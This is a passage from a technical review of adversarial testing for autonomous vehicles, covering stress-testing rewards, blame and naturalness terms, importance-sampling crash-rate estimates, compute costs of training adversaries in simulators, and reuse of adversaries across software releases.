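| Lead car's speed range (m/s) | Imitation-trained follower | Follower trained by trial and error |
|---|---|---|
| 17 to 30 | 486.6 | 0 |
| 12 to 30 | 799.6 | 0 |
| 17 to 35 | 315.2 | 1.2 |
| 12 to 35 | 644.0 | 2.0 |

Raising the minimum speed from 12 to 17 metres per second removed 39% to 51% of the collisions with the imitation-trained follower. Lowering the maximum from 35 to 30 metres per second removed every collision with the other follower, so a tester who had used the lower limit would have found no weakness in it.

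Oddly, raising the adversary's maximum speed also led to fewer collisions with the imitation-trained follower. An adversary allowed to drive at 35 metres per second can still stay below 30, so a perfect adversary would cause at least as many collisions with the wider range. The drop must come from the search, which had more options to explore in the same number of drives.

The right-hand column is also indirect evidence that some of the crashes were avoidable. Another follower, on the same road and with the same limits on the lead car, had no collisions in two of the ranges. This isn't proof, because each follower faced only the adversaries trained against it.

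### Searching for likely failures

Fixed limits treat everything inside them as equally fair. Adaptive stress testing instead charges the adversary for unlikely behaviour and looks for the most probable route to a failure. Engineers first used it on an aircraft collision avoidance system. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. The adversary controlled how the pedestrians accelerated and also added errors to the car's measurements of them. Its reward was

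$$r=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if there is a collision}\\ -10000-1000\,d & \text{if time runs out without one}\\ -\ln(1+M) & \text{at every other step}\end{cases}$$

Here $d$ is the final distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian. $M$ is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an action is from the expected one in units of its normal variation. The expected action is for the pedestrian to walk straight at a steady speed. An action one standard deviation from this has $M=1$ and incurs a penalty of 0.69 points.

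This reward penalizes a failure to crash so heavily that even an absurd crash scores better than none. A run of 100 steps at $M=1000$ subtracts about 690 points, while a failed attempt subtracts at least 10,000. The reward therefore ranks crashes by likelihood but never rules one out. If the vehicle were very safe, the reward would still push the search towards a crash that would never happen on a real road.

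The ranking is also only approximate. One violent action with $M=10$ lowers the score by 2.4 points, while ten small ones with $M=1$ lower it by 6.9 in total. Yet under the bell curve that Koren and colleagues assume, the ten small actions are far more probable, since they lower the log-probability by 5 instead of 50. This problem affected one of their two search methods, which left tiny measurement errors at every step that added up to a large penalty.

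Koren and colleagues tested three starting arrangements. In two, the pedestrian was to blame for the crash that the search found, for example by turning towards the car. In the third, the pedestrian simply walked into the road and the car hit them, because its software ignored anyone who had not yet stepped off the kerb. They blame the car for this crash and suggest extending its sensing beyond the kerb.

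The crash that was the car's fault was also by far the most likely, with a total penalty of 1.7 points, against 62 and 52 for the other two. This makes sense, since a vehicle that crashes when everyone else behaves normally probably has something wrong with it. But whether the most likely crash was the car's fault depended on the starting positions. From the other two positions, it was the pedestrian's fault, and the engineer learned nothing about how to improve the car.

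### Adding a term for blame

Koren and colleagues concluded that the search should count only crashes for which the vehicle is responsible. That requires a formal rule for responsibility. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) takes one from responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that would prevent all collisions if everyone followed them. The RSS minimum safe distance is much like $d_{\text{stop}}$, but it also allows for the follower accelerating before it reacts. Once two road users are too close both lengthwise and sideways, each must make a "proper response", such as braking at a required rate, and one that doesn't is responsible for the crash.

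Corso and colleagues measured the fraction of time steps $f_{\text{imp}}$ in which the car's response was improper. A crash counted as a failure only if

$$f_{\text{imp}}>f_{\text{crit}}$$

where the tester chooses $f_{\text{crit}}$. Such a crash scores 0, and a run that ends without one loses at least 10,000 points, as before. They replaced the distance term in that penalty with one based on $f_{\text{imp}}$, to steer the search towards runs in which the car misbehaves. (The published formula takes away more points as $f_{\text{imp}}$ rises, which would steer the search the other way. Given their explanation, this is probably a misprint.)

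They trained one adversary with each reward and sampled 1,000 action sequences from each. With the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of crash. Typically, the pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it drove past. With the blame term, every crash included some improper driving, and in most of them the car responded improperly for more than a quarter of the run. They discuss how blame was distributed, but not how many fewer crashes the adversary caused with the blame term.

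In one of the blameworthy crashes, the car failed to stop for a pedestrian directly in front of it because the adversary had corrupted its measurements. RSS correctly classifies that response as improper, but the fault may lie in how the car handles bad data rather than in its driving decisions.

The constants a tester chooses also affect which vehicle is blamed for a crash. Corso and colleagues set the reaction time $\rho$ to zero because their simulated car had no delay. In the cut-in example, changing $\rho$ from 0.5 to 0 reduces the safe distance from 50.7 to 35.7 metres, so the same NPC cut-in at 40 metres is classified as safe instead of dangerous.

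In a separate experiment with two cars and two pedestrians, the search was rewarded for finding crashes that differed from earlier ones. With the original reward, it had found 25 failures, and in all of them a pedestrian moved too close to a car that had already stopped. With the new reward, it again found 25, but in four the lead car failed to brake enough for a pedestrian, and in six the second car got too close to the first. The new reward was not based on blame. It helped because the easiest failures to find were the pedestrians' fault, so looking for different ones eventually led to the cars' mistakes.

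### Staying close to recorded drivers

RSS judges the vehicle's response. Another approach is to judge the adversary, by asking whether a person would drive that way. Hao, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors*, first trained a network to imitate drivers recorded on an American highway and at an urban junction. A second network tried to tell the imitation from the recordings, and the imitator improved by fooling it. They then trained an adversary with a reward for staying close to the imitator:

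$$r=r_{\text{adv}}+0.02\,r_{\text{nat}},\qquad r_{\text{nat}}=\frac{25-D}{25}\ \text{, kept between 0 and 1}$$

$D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the action distributions of the human model and the adversary, and it is 0 when the two match. When $D$ is 5, $r_{\text{nat}}$ is 0.8 and adds 0.016 points to the step's reward. This looks tiny compared with the adversarial part, which gives up to 1 point for closing in on the tested vehicle and another for hitting it.

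The naturalness term still had a clear effect. In 2,000 simulated highway tests, the adversary hit the tested vehicle in 42.17% of runs with the term and 62.84% without it. It also hit fewer bystanders with the term. Hao and colleagues sorted the crashes into ten types and found that the term eliminated the three strangest, which included rear-to-rear collisions.

The naturalness term makes the adversary's driving closer to human, but still not human. Ordinary simulated drivers accelerated at up to 2.1 m/s², while the adversary reached 10.6 m/s² without the term and 6.3 m/s² with it. Even with the term, its steering commands went up to 1.64 radians (94 degrees), which is further than a car's front wheels can turn. Hao and colleagues report a 44% improvement on the highway in a score that combines naturalness with strength of attack. At the junction they report only 1%, and if the two parts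 count equally there, the adversary without the naturalness term scores higher.

A crash can be unavoidable even when the adversary drives naturally. Impatient people cut in at 10 metres, and an adversary that copies them will sometimes leave the ego vehicle no way to avoid a collision.

### An adversary that misjudges the risk

Human drivers mostly cause crashes by mistake. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Driving Behavior Generation Incorporating Human Risk Cognition for Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation*, built an adversary on that basis. It earns points for speed and for avoiding a collision, as a normal driver would, but it misjudges how likely a collision is. They borrowed the distortion from cumulative prospect theory, an account of how people make decisions under risk. A true probability $p$ counts as

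$$\omega(p)=\frac{p^{\eta}}{\big(p^{\eta}+(1-p)^{\eta}\big)^{1/\eta}}$$

At $\eta=1$ the driver judges risk correctly. At $\eta=0.9$, a 90% chance of a crash counts as 87.5%. At $\eta=0.1$, it counts as 0.3%.

The tested car, travelling at 20 metres per second, changed lanes in front of the adversary. The adversary was up to 80 metres behind, travelling at 20 to 30 metres per second, and could only speed up or slow down. For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained a hostile adversary that gained a point for a collision and lost one otherwise. They also trained a conservative one that judged risk correctly.

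They divided the 1,600 starting conditions into three zones. In the "crazy" zone, a crash requires the adversary to accelerate hard at a car far ahead. In the "hesitant" zone, the adversary is close and much faster, so it would pass safely if it didn't slow down. They call the rest "reasonable". The last three columns give the share of runs in each zone that ended in a collision.

| Adversary | Collisions | Hesitant | Reasonable | Crazy |
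|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 1,392 | 100% | 100% | 76.7% |
| Misjudges risk badly ($\eta=0.1$) | 323 | 2.7% | 68.6% | 2.5% |
| Misjudges risk slightly ($\eta=0.9$) | 167 | 11.9% | 31.3% | 0% |
| Conservative | 168 | 56.7% | 2.3% | 0% |

These rates imply that about 427 runs started in the reasonable zone. The hostile adversary crashed in all of them, but they made up only 31% of its collisions. The adversary with $\eta=0.1$ crashed in about 293 of them, which made up 91% of its collisions. So modelling misjudgement removed nearly a third of the crashes in reasonable-zone runs and almost all of the others. An engineer who has to review each crash by hand might accept losing some reasonable crashes to avoid reviewing the rest.

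The zones are Liu and colleagues' rough division of the starting conditions, and they don't show whether a particular crash was avoidable. The model of human error is also doubtful as a description of real drivers at its most productive setting, $\eta=0.1$. The formula then turns a 1% risk into 0.5% and a 90% risk into 0.3%, so the driver would fear a small risk more than a near certainty.

### Counting each crash at its natural rate

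All these remedies are meant to produce fairer crashes. Importance sampling instead keeps the unfair ones but gives less weight to crashes whose causes are rarer on real roads.

As *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) sets out, the crash rate in ordinary traffic is the average of an indicator that is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, over drives $x$ that occur with their natural probability $p(x)$. To speed up the test, a tester samples drives from a more dangerous distribution $q(x)$ and corrects for it:

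$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

$I(x_i)$ is the indicator and $n$ is the number of tests. The estimate is correct on average as long as every crash that is possible under $p$ is also possible under $q$.

Suppose the car ahead brakes hard in 1 of every 10,000 encounters, and the ego vehicle hits it in 20% of those. The true crash rate is then 2 in 100,000. Now let the NPC brake hard in half of the tests. In 1,000 tests, it brakes about 500 times and the ego vehicle crashes about 100 times. Each crash gets a weight of $0.0001/0.5=0.0002$, so the estimate is

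$$\frac{100\times 0.0002}{1000}=0.00002$$

which is the true rate. The raw figure of 10% was 5,000 times too high. Getting the standard error down to 10% of the rate takes about 5 million natural encounters, but only about 900 of the altered ones.

This also answers the objection about cars that ram. If drivers almost never swerve into the side of a neighbouring car, a crash of that type gets a tiny weight. The estimate still includes unavoidable crashes, but only in proportion to how often they happen on real roads.

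The method becomes unreliable when the tester alters too much. The weight of a whole drive is the product of the weights of all its altered actions. Altering the actions of ten NPCs at each of 100 time steps gives 1,000 weights to multiply. If each were 0.9, the product would be about $10^{-46}$, and if each were 1.1, about $10^{41}$. A few drives with enormous weights would then dominate the estimate.

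### One hostile car at a chosen moment

*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by altering very little. Its test traffic, called the "naturalistic and adversarial driving environment" (NADE), relies on most crashes being brief and involving few vehicles. Crashes with one or two vehicles accounted for about 91.5% of the fatal injuries on American roads in 2018.

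The traffic model is based on recordings of Michigan drivers, which show how often people took each of 33 actions in each situation. The actions are a lane change to either side and 31 levels of acceleration. Every second, each NPC in the simulator picks an action with those frequencies, so the traffic is natural by default. A learned model estimates how much each nearby car's possible actions would challenge the ego vehicle. When the challenge is high, the system makes that car's dangerous actions more likely, while the other cars keep following the recorded frequencies.

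*Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) expresses this as $q(x)=q(x_c)\,p(x_{-c})$, where $x_c$ is the few critical actions and $x_{-c}$ is everything else. The unaltered actions have the same probability under $p$ and $q$, so their probabilities cancel and the weight is $p(x_c)/q(x_c)$.

Testers usually can't see inside the ego vehicle's software, so they train the challenge model on stand-ins for the vehicle. A poor stand-in slows the test because the system picks the wrong moments to challenge the vehicle, but it doesn't bias the result as long as every natural action remains possible.

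Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, replaced more of the design with learning. A neural network decides when an NPC should turn hostile, what it should do and with what probability. Its reward contains no hand-made terms for distance or speed:

$$r(x)=-\,I(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\cdot\frac{p(x)}{q_b(x)}$$

Here $q$ is the traffic the network would produce, and $q_b$ is the fixed traffic that supplies its training data. Only crashes add to the training loss, and a crash adds more when its weight is large. Large weights make the estimate noisy, so the network minimizes the loss by making likely crashes common in the test.

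"Dense" refers to the training method, which discards every moment in which no crash is close and joins up the rest, so the signal from a crash goes directly to the decisions that mattered. In a simpler task, where the network controlled the eight nearest cars and got 20 points per crash, this discarded 99.3% of the time steps. Liu and Feng's inequality implies that using every time step would multiply the noise in each update by at least 143. Ordinary reinforcement learning got stuck at the start of that task, while the dense version learned to cause crashes.

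### The speed-up, and what it rests on

Feng and colleagues tested the full 2023 system in 400-metre drives on a simulated two-lane highway. The ego vehicle crashed in about 1.6 of every 10 million drives in natural traffic and 3.2 of every 1,000 in hostile traffic, or about 20,000 times as often. After weighting, the hostile traffic gave the same crash rate as the natural traffic. The team also compared crash types and impact speeds.

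To reach the same precision, the test needed 91,000 drives on average instead of 190 million, about 2,100 times fewer. That is roughly 36,000 kilometres instead of 76 million. This factor is a tenth of the increase in crashes because the weights vary from one crash to the next, and averaging out that variation takes extra drives. Across the experiments, which included a real car on two test tracks surrounded by virtual traffic, the reported speed-ups ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 times.

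Raw crash rates can mislead testers about whether an adversary is improving. One version, trained on its own latest traffic, caused more and more crashes as training went on, but its weighted estimate was below the true rate.

The estimate depends on $p$. If people brake hard twice in 10,000 encounters instead of once, the estimate in the worked example is half the correct value, and more simulation won't fix the error. The recordings behind NADE covered dry highways in daylight, and its cars can't brake harder than 4 m/s². The lead car in Kuutti and colleagues' test braked at up to 6 m/s². If a vehicle fails only when the car ahead brakes harder than 4 m/s², the failure has zero probability in NADE.

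### Measuring realism in 2026

Recent work has focused more on realism than on avoidability. Chang and colleagues address both to some extent. They require the adversary to keep itself safe, which rules out ramming but not a sudden stop that leaves the car behind no room. They also measured how much their adversary's driving diverged from a normal driver's. On the multi-lane highway, the divergence was 0.009, compared with 0.087 for cross-entropy search, but both figures varied by more than 0.14 between runs, so the difference may be due to chance.

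Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation*, argue that real road users aren't adversaries and that near misses matter as much as crashes. Their generator turns ordinary scenes into risky ones without rewarding any car for colliding. It learns from about 500 risky situations found in real driving logs and a larger number of simulated ones. It produced near misses in 45.8% of scenes, compared with 30.2% for STRIVE, an older method that adjusts traffic until it collides with the ego vehicle. The new generator's speeds and accelerations were slightly closer to real ones than STRIVE's, but STRIVE matched real jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) better.

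A near miss is in one way a better test case than a crash, because someone avoided the collision and so we know it was avoidable. A vehicle that crashes in the same situation has probably made a mistake.

Hu and colleagues compared simulated drivers with real ones at a junction, using five measures of an encounter. These include the time to collision when a driver starts adjusting speed, and how fast the two cars are approaching each other when the adjustment ends. Compared with SMART, a leading traffic generator, their agent reduced the mismatch with real encounters by 39.9% to 87.1%. The two predicted where cars would go almost equally well, with average errors of 0.57 and 0.59 metres. So a simulated car can follow a realistic path and still interact unrealistically with other drivers, which a test of positions alone would miss.

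Hu and colleagues trained the agent on the five measures they used to judge it, so some of the improvement is to be expected. They also did not test an autonomous vehicle, so the result is about the quality of the traffic, not any vehicle's faults.

The clearest recent guarantee that a crash is avoidable is still the one in the 2025 autopilot tests by Li and colleagues, but it depends on the other cars following a fixed plan. An adversary that reacts to the vehicle can remove the safe option partway through the test.

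### What a failure rate supports in a safety argument

An adversarial failure rate depends on the test as well as the vehicle. In the table of speed ranges, the same imitation-trained follower crashed in 13% of drives under one pair of speed limits and 32% under another. More training for the adversary or a closer starting position could also have changed the rate. A developer therefore can't quote such a rate as the vehicle's risk, or compare it with a rate from someone else's test.

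The crash rate can support a comparison between two vehicles or two releases if the tester gives the adversary the same limits and training budget for both and counts only avoidable crashes. Even then, a lower rate may mean that the adversary happened to train poorly, so the comparison needs several training runs for each vehicle or release.

A single avoidable crash supports a stronger claim than the crash rate does. The follower that kept accelerating towards a braking car had a specific defect, and this would be true even if the adversary had found it only once instead of 11,227 times. To argue how often a vehicle will crash on the road, a developer needs the weighted estimate and evidence that the traffic model is right about rare behaviour. That evidence is hard to get because measuring how often people do rare things takes a great deal of recorded driving.

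## What does it cost to train an adversary, and can the cost be cut?

Comparing two releases of a vehicle fairly takes several training runs for each, so the cost of a run limits how often a developer can make the comparison. The total time is a product of a few numbers:

$$\text{time}=V\times K\times(R+S)\times N\times t$$

$V$ is the number of vehicle versions under test, and $K$ is the number of adversaries per version, for example one for each road or type of accident. $R$ is the number of trial runs spent choosing a reward. $S$ is the number of random seeds, meaning repeat runs that differ only in their random numbers. $N$ is the number of steps in a run, and $t$ is the time per step. In the formula, a reward trial is as long as a final run.

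### Counting the steps

CRASH is close to the simplest case, with two cars on two lanes. Kulkarni and colleagues ran ten trials of 10 million steps each, 100 million in total, not counting the earlier trials they used to choose the reward weights.

AED also used 10 million steps per run, but Qiu and colleagues needed many more runs. They tested three vehicles ($V=3$), each in 12 settings ($K=12$) that combined two roads, either two or three adversarial cars, and three accident types. With three seeds, that makes 108 runs and 1.08 billion steps. This count excludes any runs used to test the six candidate rewards that the language model wrote for each accident type. If every candidate had a full-length run in every setting, $R$ would be 6, which would add 2.16 billion steps and bring the total to 3.24 billion.

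The highway test by Kuutti and colleagues was similar in scale. It ran for 8,000 simulated hours at 25 steps a second, or 720 million steps.

The same number of steps can represent very different amounts of driving in different papers. At 40 milliseconds per step, ten million steps are 111 hours of driving. If the cars choose an action once a second, as in the work of Doreste and colleagues, ten million steps are almost four months.

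Some of this training may be unnecessary. In the merging test in *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents*, which ran in CARLA in 2019, the adversary caused crashes in 71% of episodes after 2.5 hours of training and 76% after 9.4 hours. A tester who only wants to know whether the vehicle can fail has little reason to train for the last seven hours. The choice of algorithm mattered more in a second test in the paper, where a car followed an adversary in one lane. A neural network needed 1.9 hours on average and a lookup table needed 4.8, and both adversaries succeeded in about 55% of episodes.

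### How long a step takes

At an assumed 20 steps a second, 10 million steps take 500,000 seconds, or 5.8 days. AED's 108 runs, one after another, would take 625 days. (CRASH and AED both used HighwayEnv, a much lighter simulator than CARLA, so neither team faced a bill like this.)

Measured speeds for CARLA are somewhat better. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary driving agent in the simulator, giving it the true positions of other road users instead of camera images. Ten million steps took 32 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), or 87 steps a second including the time spent updating the network. They then changed the training parameters, making four passes over each batch of experience instead of 20. Training time fell to 22 hours, or 126 steps a second, and the agent also drove better.

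They reached these speeds only after rewriting the benchmark code around the simulator, which could take up to 60 seconds to reset between episodes. Slow resets are especially bad for adversarial training because a crash ends the episode. If episodes last 200 steps, ten million steps contain 50,000 episodes, and a 60-second reset before each one adds up to about 35 days. As the adversary improves, its episodes get shorter and resets take up a larger share of the training time. Jaeger and colleagues avoided much of the delay by keeping each copy of the simulator in one town, so that it did not have to reload the map.

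Running more copies at once also helps. With eight GPUs, the same team collected 300 million steps in a week, or about 500 a second. But more copies produce larger batches of experience, and not every reward works with large batches. Jaeger and colleagues compared a popular reward that adds up several hand-made terms with a simple one for progress along the route. When they made the batches four times larger, the agent with the hand-made reward fell from 34 points to 2 on a 100-point driving score. On many routes it had learned not to drive, because it still scored well on the terms for position and direction. The agent with the simple reward rose from 21 to 38. Their experiment trained ordinary drivers, but adversary rewards like the one in CRASH also add up several terms, so a tester should check for this failure before renting more machines.

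### Agent steps and scene steps

Some simulators are far faster because they leave out most of the detail. *GPUDrive* (Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues, 2024) represents road users as boxes and roads as lines, and runs hundreds of traffic scenes in parallel on one GPU. To save computation, it checks for collisions only between objects near each other and drops most of the points that describe straight stretches of road. Training cars to complete ten recorded scenes took under three minutes in GPUDrive, compared with about ten hours in Nocturne, an older simulator that runs on CPUs.

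*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) used GPUDrive to train ordinary simulated drivers for 2 billion steps in 24 hours on one A100. At that rate, 10 million steps would take about seven minutes.

These are agent steps, however. If a scene has 11 learning cars and the simulator moves it forward once, it counts 11 steps. Kazemkhani and colleagues define the speed as

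$$\text{agent steps per second}=\frac{S\times\sum_{k}|A_k|}{\Delta T}$$

where $|A_k|$ is the number of agents in scene $k$, $S$ is the number of times each scene moves forward, and $\Delta T$ is the time taken. In self-play every car runs the same network, so each car's experience is useful for training. With a single adversary there is only one learner per scene, and the steps of the other cars teach it nothing.

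The recorded scenes contain 10.8 controllable cars on average, so 2 billion agent steps a day is about 185 million scene steps a day. At that rate, a run of 10 million scene steps takes 78 minutes, compared with seven minutes for 10 million agent steps. A two-car test probably takes less time, since a scene with fewer cars is quicker to simulate.

| Simulator and speed | One run of 10 million steps | AED's 108 runs |
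|---|---|---|
| Assumed, 20 steps/s | 5.8 days | 625 days |
| CARLA, one GPU, 126 steps/s | 22 hours | 99 days |
| CARLA, eight GPUs, 496 steps/s | 5.6 hours | 25 days |
| GPUDrive, 2,100 scene steps/s | 78 minutes | 5.8 days |
| GPUDrive, 23,000 agent steps/s | 7 minutes | 13 hours |

GPUDrive peaks at 2.3 million agent steps a second, but that figure includes parked cars and was measured without any training. The peak is about 200,000 when counting only cars that have somewhere to go. Cornelisse and colleagues trained at roughly a ninth of that speed. Their hardware and settings may explain part of the gap, but they probably spent most of the time running and updating the network. If so, a faster simulator would have saved them little time.

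### When the vehicle's own software sets the pace

Running the frozen vehicle causes the same problem on a larger scale, because at every step the simulator has to wait for the vehicle's software to choose an action. If the software took 50 milliseconds to process one set of sensor data, the run would be limited to 20 steps a second even if the simulator itself took no time, and it would be back to 5.8 days.

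Testers can run many copies of the software at once, but each copy needs a machine. With 64 copies, the run in this example would finish in 2.2 hours and still use 139 hours of machine time. Running simulators in parallel can also take substantial engineering. *CLEAR* (2026) trained a camera-based driving model in CARLA for 100 million steps, using 64 parallel simulators. CARLA crashed often, and the simulators competed with the model for the same hardware, so the team moved them to separate machines connected to a cluster of H100s, a newer GPU than the A100. Training an adversary against a frozen driving model would be a little easier, because the driving model only has to run, not learn, but the simulators would still have to render its camera images.

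Cameras can slow simulation considerably. According to *Car-STAGE* (2025), one extra camera in a standard CARLA set-up added 1,500 to 2,000 seconds to the time needed for 2,000 frames, or up to a second per frame. Most of this time seems to be spent saving the data. With a more efficient pipeline, the extra camera added about 50 seconds, or 25 milliseconds per frame. The lower figure is the better guide for adversarial training, which doesn't need to save every image, but even 25 milliseconds per camera would limit a car with one camera to 40 steps a second on a single machine.

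A fast simulator may also lack inputs that the vehicle needs. GPUDrive can simulate a laser scanner, but the version Kazemkhani and colleagues describe does not properly represent lanes, so a planner that relies on a lane map would need extra work to run in it. GPUDrive suits tests of small neural networks that read positions and speeds. A company with a complete driving system would have to extract the planner or build a simplified stand-in, then check whether an adversary trained on the stand-in also defeats the complete system.

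### Does an old adversary work on a new release?

The same doubt arises whenever the vehicle's software changes. If $\hat\mu_0$ is an adversary trained against the old release $\pi_0$, and $\pi_1$ is the new release, then

$$\min_{\mu}J(\pi_1,\mu)\;\le\;J(\pi_1,\hat\mu_0)$$

where $J$ is the vehicle's score, as before. The new release may do much worse against a fresh adversary. A crash caused by the old adversary is therefore still a real finding, while a clean record against it is weak evidence of safety.

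CRASH includes a direct measurement. Kulkarni and colleagues trained an adversary against a vehicle, retrained the vehicle to survive it, trained the adversary further against the new version, and so on for five rounds. They then ran every adversary against every version for 100 episodes. In the simplest form of the experiment, where each side trained only against its latest opponent, the crash rates were:

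| Vehicle version | First adversary, reused | Adversary updated for this version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 86% |
| 1 | 40% | 87% |
| 2 | 32% | 67% |
| 3 | 66% | 70% |
| 4 | 83% | 77% |
| 5 | 62% | – |

For versions 1 and 2, a tester who kept using the first adversary would have seen a large improvement, mostly because the adversary was out of date. By version 4, the old adversary did as well as the updated one, since the six-point difference between them is within what chance would produce in 100 episodes. So the age of an adversary doesn't predict how well it will work.

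Reused adversaries were still useful for falsification despite the drop to 32%. Each of the five caused crashes against all six versions, and the lowest rate was 17%. But the six versions were weak drivers on a simple road. Against a vehicle that hardly ever fails, an adversary that loses more than half its effectiveness could find no failures at all.

This was also a severe test, since version 1 had trained specifically to survive the first adversary. An ordinary software update might change the vehicle's behaviour much less, and *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents* gives a theorem for that case. Let $\tau$ be the margin by which the old release broke its specification. Suppose that, whatever the adversary does, the new release always stays within $\epsilon$ of what the old one would have done, both in position and in the quantities the specification measures. If $\epsilon<\tau$,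 the same attack still works.

For example, an attack might leave the old release 1.5 metres short of its required safe distance. If the new release never differs from the old one by more than 1 metre, the attack leaves it at least 0.5 metres short. But a release that fixes the fault has to differ by at least 1.5 metres during that attack, so the theorem applies only to releases in which the fault remains, and it doesn't cover new faults. A tester would also have to establish $\epsilon$, which is hard for a large neural network.

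A similar result in the same paper covers new starting positions. If the adversary's expected reward from the new start differs from the old one by less than $\delta$, the margin is still at least $\tau-\delta/\gamma^T$, where $\gamma$ is the discount and $T$ is the length of the episode. The bound weakens quickly as episodes get longer. With a discount of 0.99 and 500 steps, $\gamma^T$ is 0.0066, so the bound is positive only if $\delta$ is less than about 0.66% of $\tau$.

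The paper's experiments with a changed opponent used a board game in which one agent chased another around a four-by-four grid. During training, the fleeing agent moved two cells at a time, and the chaser caught it from 68% of starting positions. Without retraining, the chaser also caught a one-cell mover from 68% of positions and a three- or four-cell mover from 73%, while a chaser that moved at random succeeded from at most 7%. These changes of opponent are smaller than the step sizes suggest, because a four-cell step never fits on a board four cells wide, so the fleeing agent follows its rule for blocked moves instead. On a ten-by-ten board, the trained chaser's success rate fell to 9%. The CARLA experiments tested the adversaries from new starting positions but not against new driving software, so CRASH is the better guide for cars.

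### Updating an adversary instead of starting again

Each adversary in CRASH started from the previous adversary's weights, which should take less training than starting from random weights. The experiment did not compare the two approaches.

Cornelisse and colleagues did measure how long it takes to update trained drivers, although these were not adversaries. In 13 scenes designed for the purpose, the drivers reached goals behind them only 54% of the time. The original training had taken a day, but less than 15 minutes of further training on those scenes raised the success rate to 100%.

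At the speed of the original training, a fifteen-minute update takes about 21 million agent steps, twice as many as a whole run in CRASH. The update was quick mainly because the simulator was fast. In CARLA, at 126 steps a second, the same number of steps would take almost two days. The drivers also practised on the same 13 scenes used to measure their success, so the result doesn't show that the new skill would carry over to other scenes.

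It makes sense for a tester to run the old adversaries against a new release first, since 100 episodes take very little compute. If one of them causes an avoidable crash, the developer has something to fix. Further training is worthwhile when the old adversaries cause no avoidable crashes.

### Building a crash without training a driver

Generating a dangerous car's path directly takes less compute than training an adversary. ScenGE, the system in *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, applies this approach to the traffic around the dangerous road user that its language model scripts. CARLA adds ten ordinary cars and records their paths. ScenGE picks the four that matter most to the encounter and edits 60% of each path so that they crowd the ego vehicle or block its view. In the final test, the cars replay their edited paths.

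The editing happens offline, between simulations, so the vehicle's software doesn't have to run millions of times while a network learns. ScenGE needs 0.024 GPU-hours (86 seconds) per scenario, compared with 0.06 for AdvSim, 0.13 for Adversarial Trajectory Optimization and 0.17 for Learning-to-Collide. At these rates, the 800 scenarios in ScenGE's main experiment would take about 19 GPU-hours, compared with 48, 104 and 136 for the other methods. ScenGE's figure is an average over batches in which each script produced 20 variations, so a single scenario on its own would take more GPU time.

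The three vehicles under test, all trained by reinforcement learning, also crashed more often in these scenarios. They crashed in 82% of them on average, compared with 40% to 49% for those three older methods and a set of standard CARLA scenarios.

At these rates, the 22 GPU-hours that Jaeger and colleagues needed for 10 million steps would produce about 900 ScenGE scenarios, and the 2.5 hours spent training the merging adversary would produce about 100. These comparisons are rough because the hardware differed, but they suggest that a trained adversary has to supply hundreds of useful tests per release before it takes less compute than ScenGE, or thousands if the tester trains ten adversaries to allow for bad seeds.

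*Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (Kim and Choi, 2026) presents COSTER, a system that works backwards from the crash. COSTER takes a recorded traffic scene and finds the moment when the speeds of cars near the target vehicle are hardest to predict, which Kim and Choi treat as a sign of danger. It inserts a new car at that moment, touching the target and in a plausible position. A neural network trained on recorded traffic then generates a path that could have brought the car there, working back one step at a time.

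Generating one such path takes 39 milliseconds, not counting the time to choose the crash or train the networks. BMT, an earlier network that also generates paths backwards, takes 536. COSTER also makes better use of the data, producing a crash from 74% of recorded scenes. Two methods that bend the path of a car already in the scene did so from about 9%, because there often isn't a suitable car nearby. COSTER drives the new car off the road in 10% of cases, compared with 62% for an earlier system that placed the car at random and used BMT.

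### When the vehicle leaves its expected path

COSTER reports a 100% collision rate because it builds the crash around the path that the target vehicle took in the recording. The rate therefore provides no information about any vehicle. If a live vehicle drives differently, the inserted car still goes to where the crash was planned.

A small difference in speed can make an attack on a fixed path fail. Suppose the recorded vehicle travels at 25 metres per second and the crash comes after four seconds, at the 100-metre mark. A vehicle driving at 24 metres per second has covered only 96 metres by then, so the attack misses by almost a car's length or becomes a different kind of encounter. If the crash comes after one second, the error is only 1 metre and the cars probably still collide. Fixed paths therefore work best for short attacks and for releases that drive much like the recorded one.

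Braking in response to the attack has the same effect. A fixed path can test whether the vehicle responds well once to a car that cuts in, but like any replayed recording, it can't adapt to that response.

Scenarios can also be much less effective against a different kind of vehicle. A further test ran ScenGE's scenarios on LMDrive, a driving system built on a large language model that uses cameras and a laser scanner. Its driving score fell from 87.7 on ordinary routes to 80.4, with a spread of 5.5 points between results. That is a modest drop for scenarios that made the other vehicles crash four times out of five, although driving scores and crash rates are not directly comparable.

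COSTER is fast enough that a tester could record each new release's driving and build new crashes around it. This would account for a change in the release's usual speed, but not for its reaction to the attacking car, which was not in the recording. Generating a new path mid-drive would not solve this either, because COSTER builds the path backwards from a crash, and the path may not begin where the attacking car is by then.

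## Why does it get harder with more vehicles?

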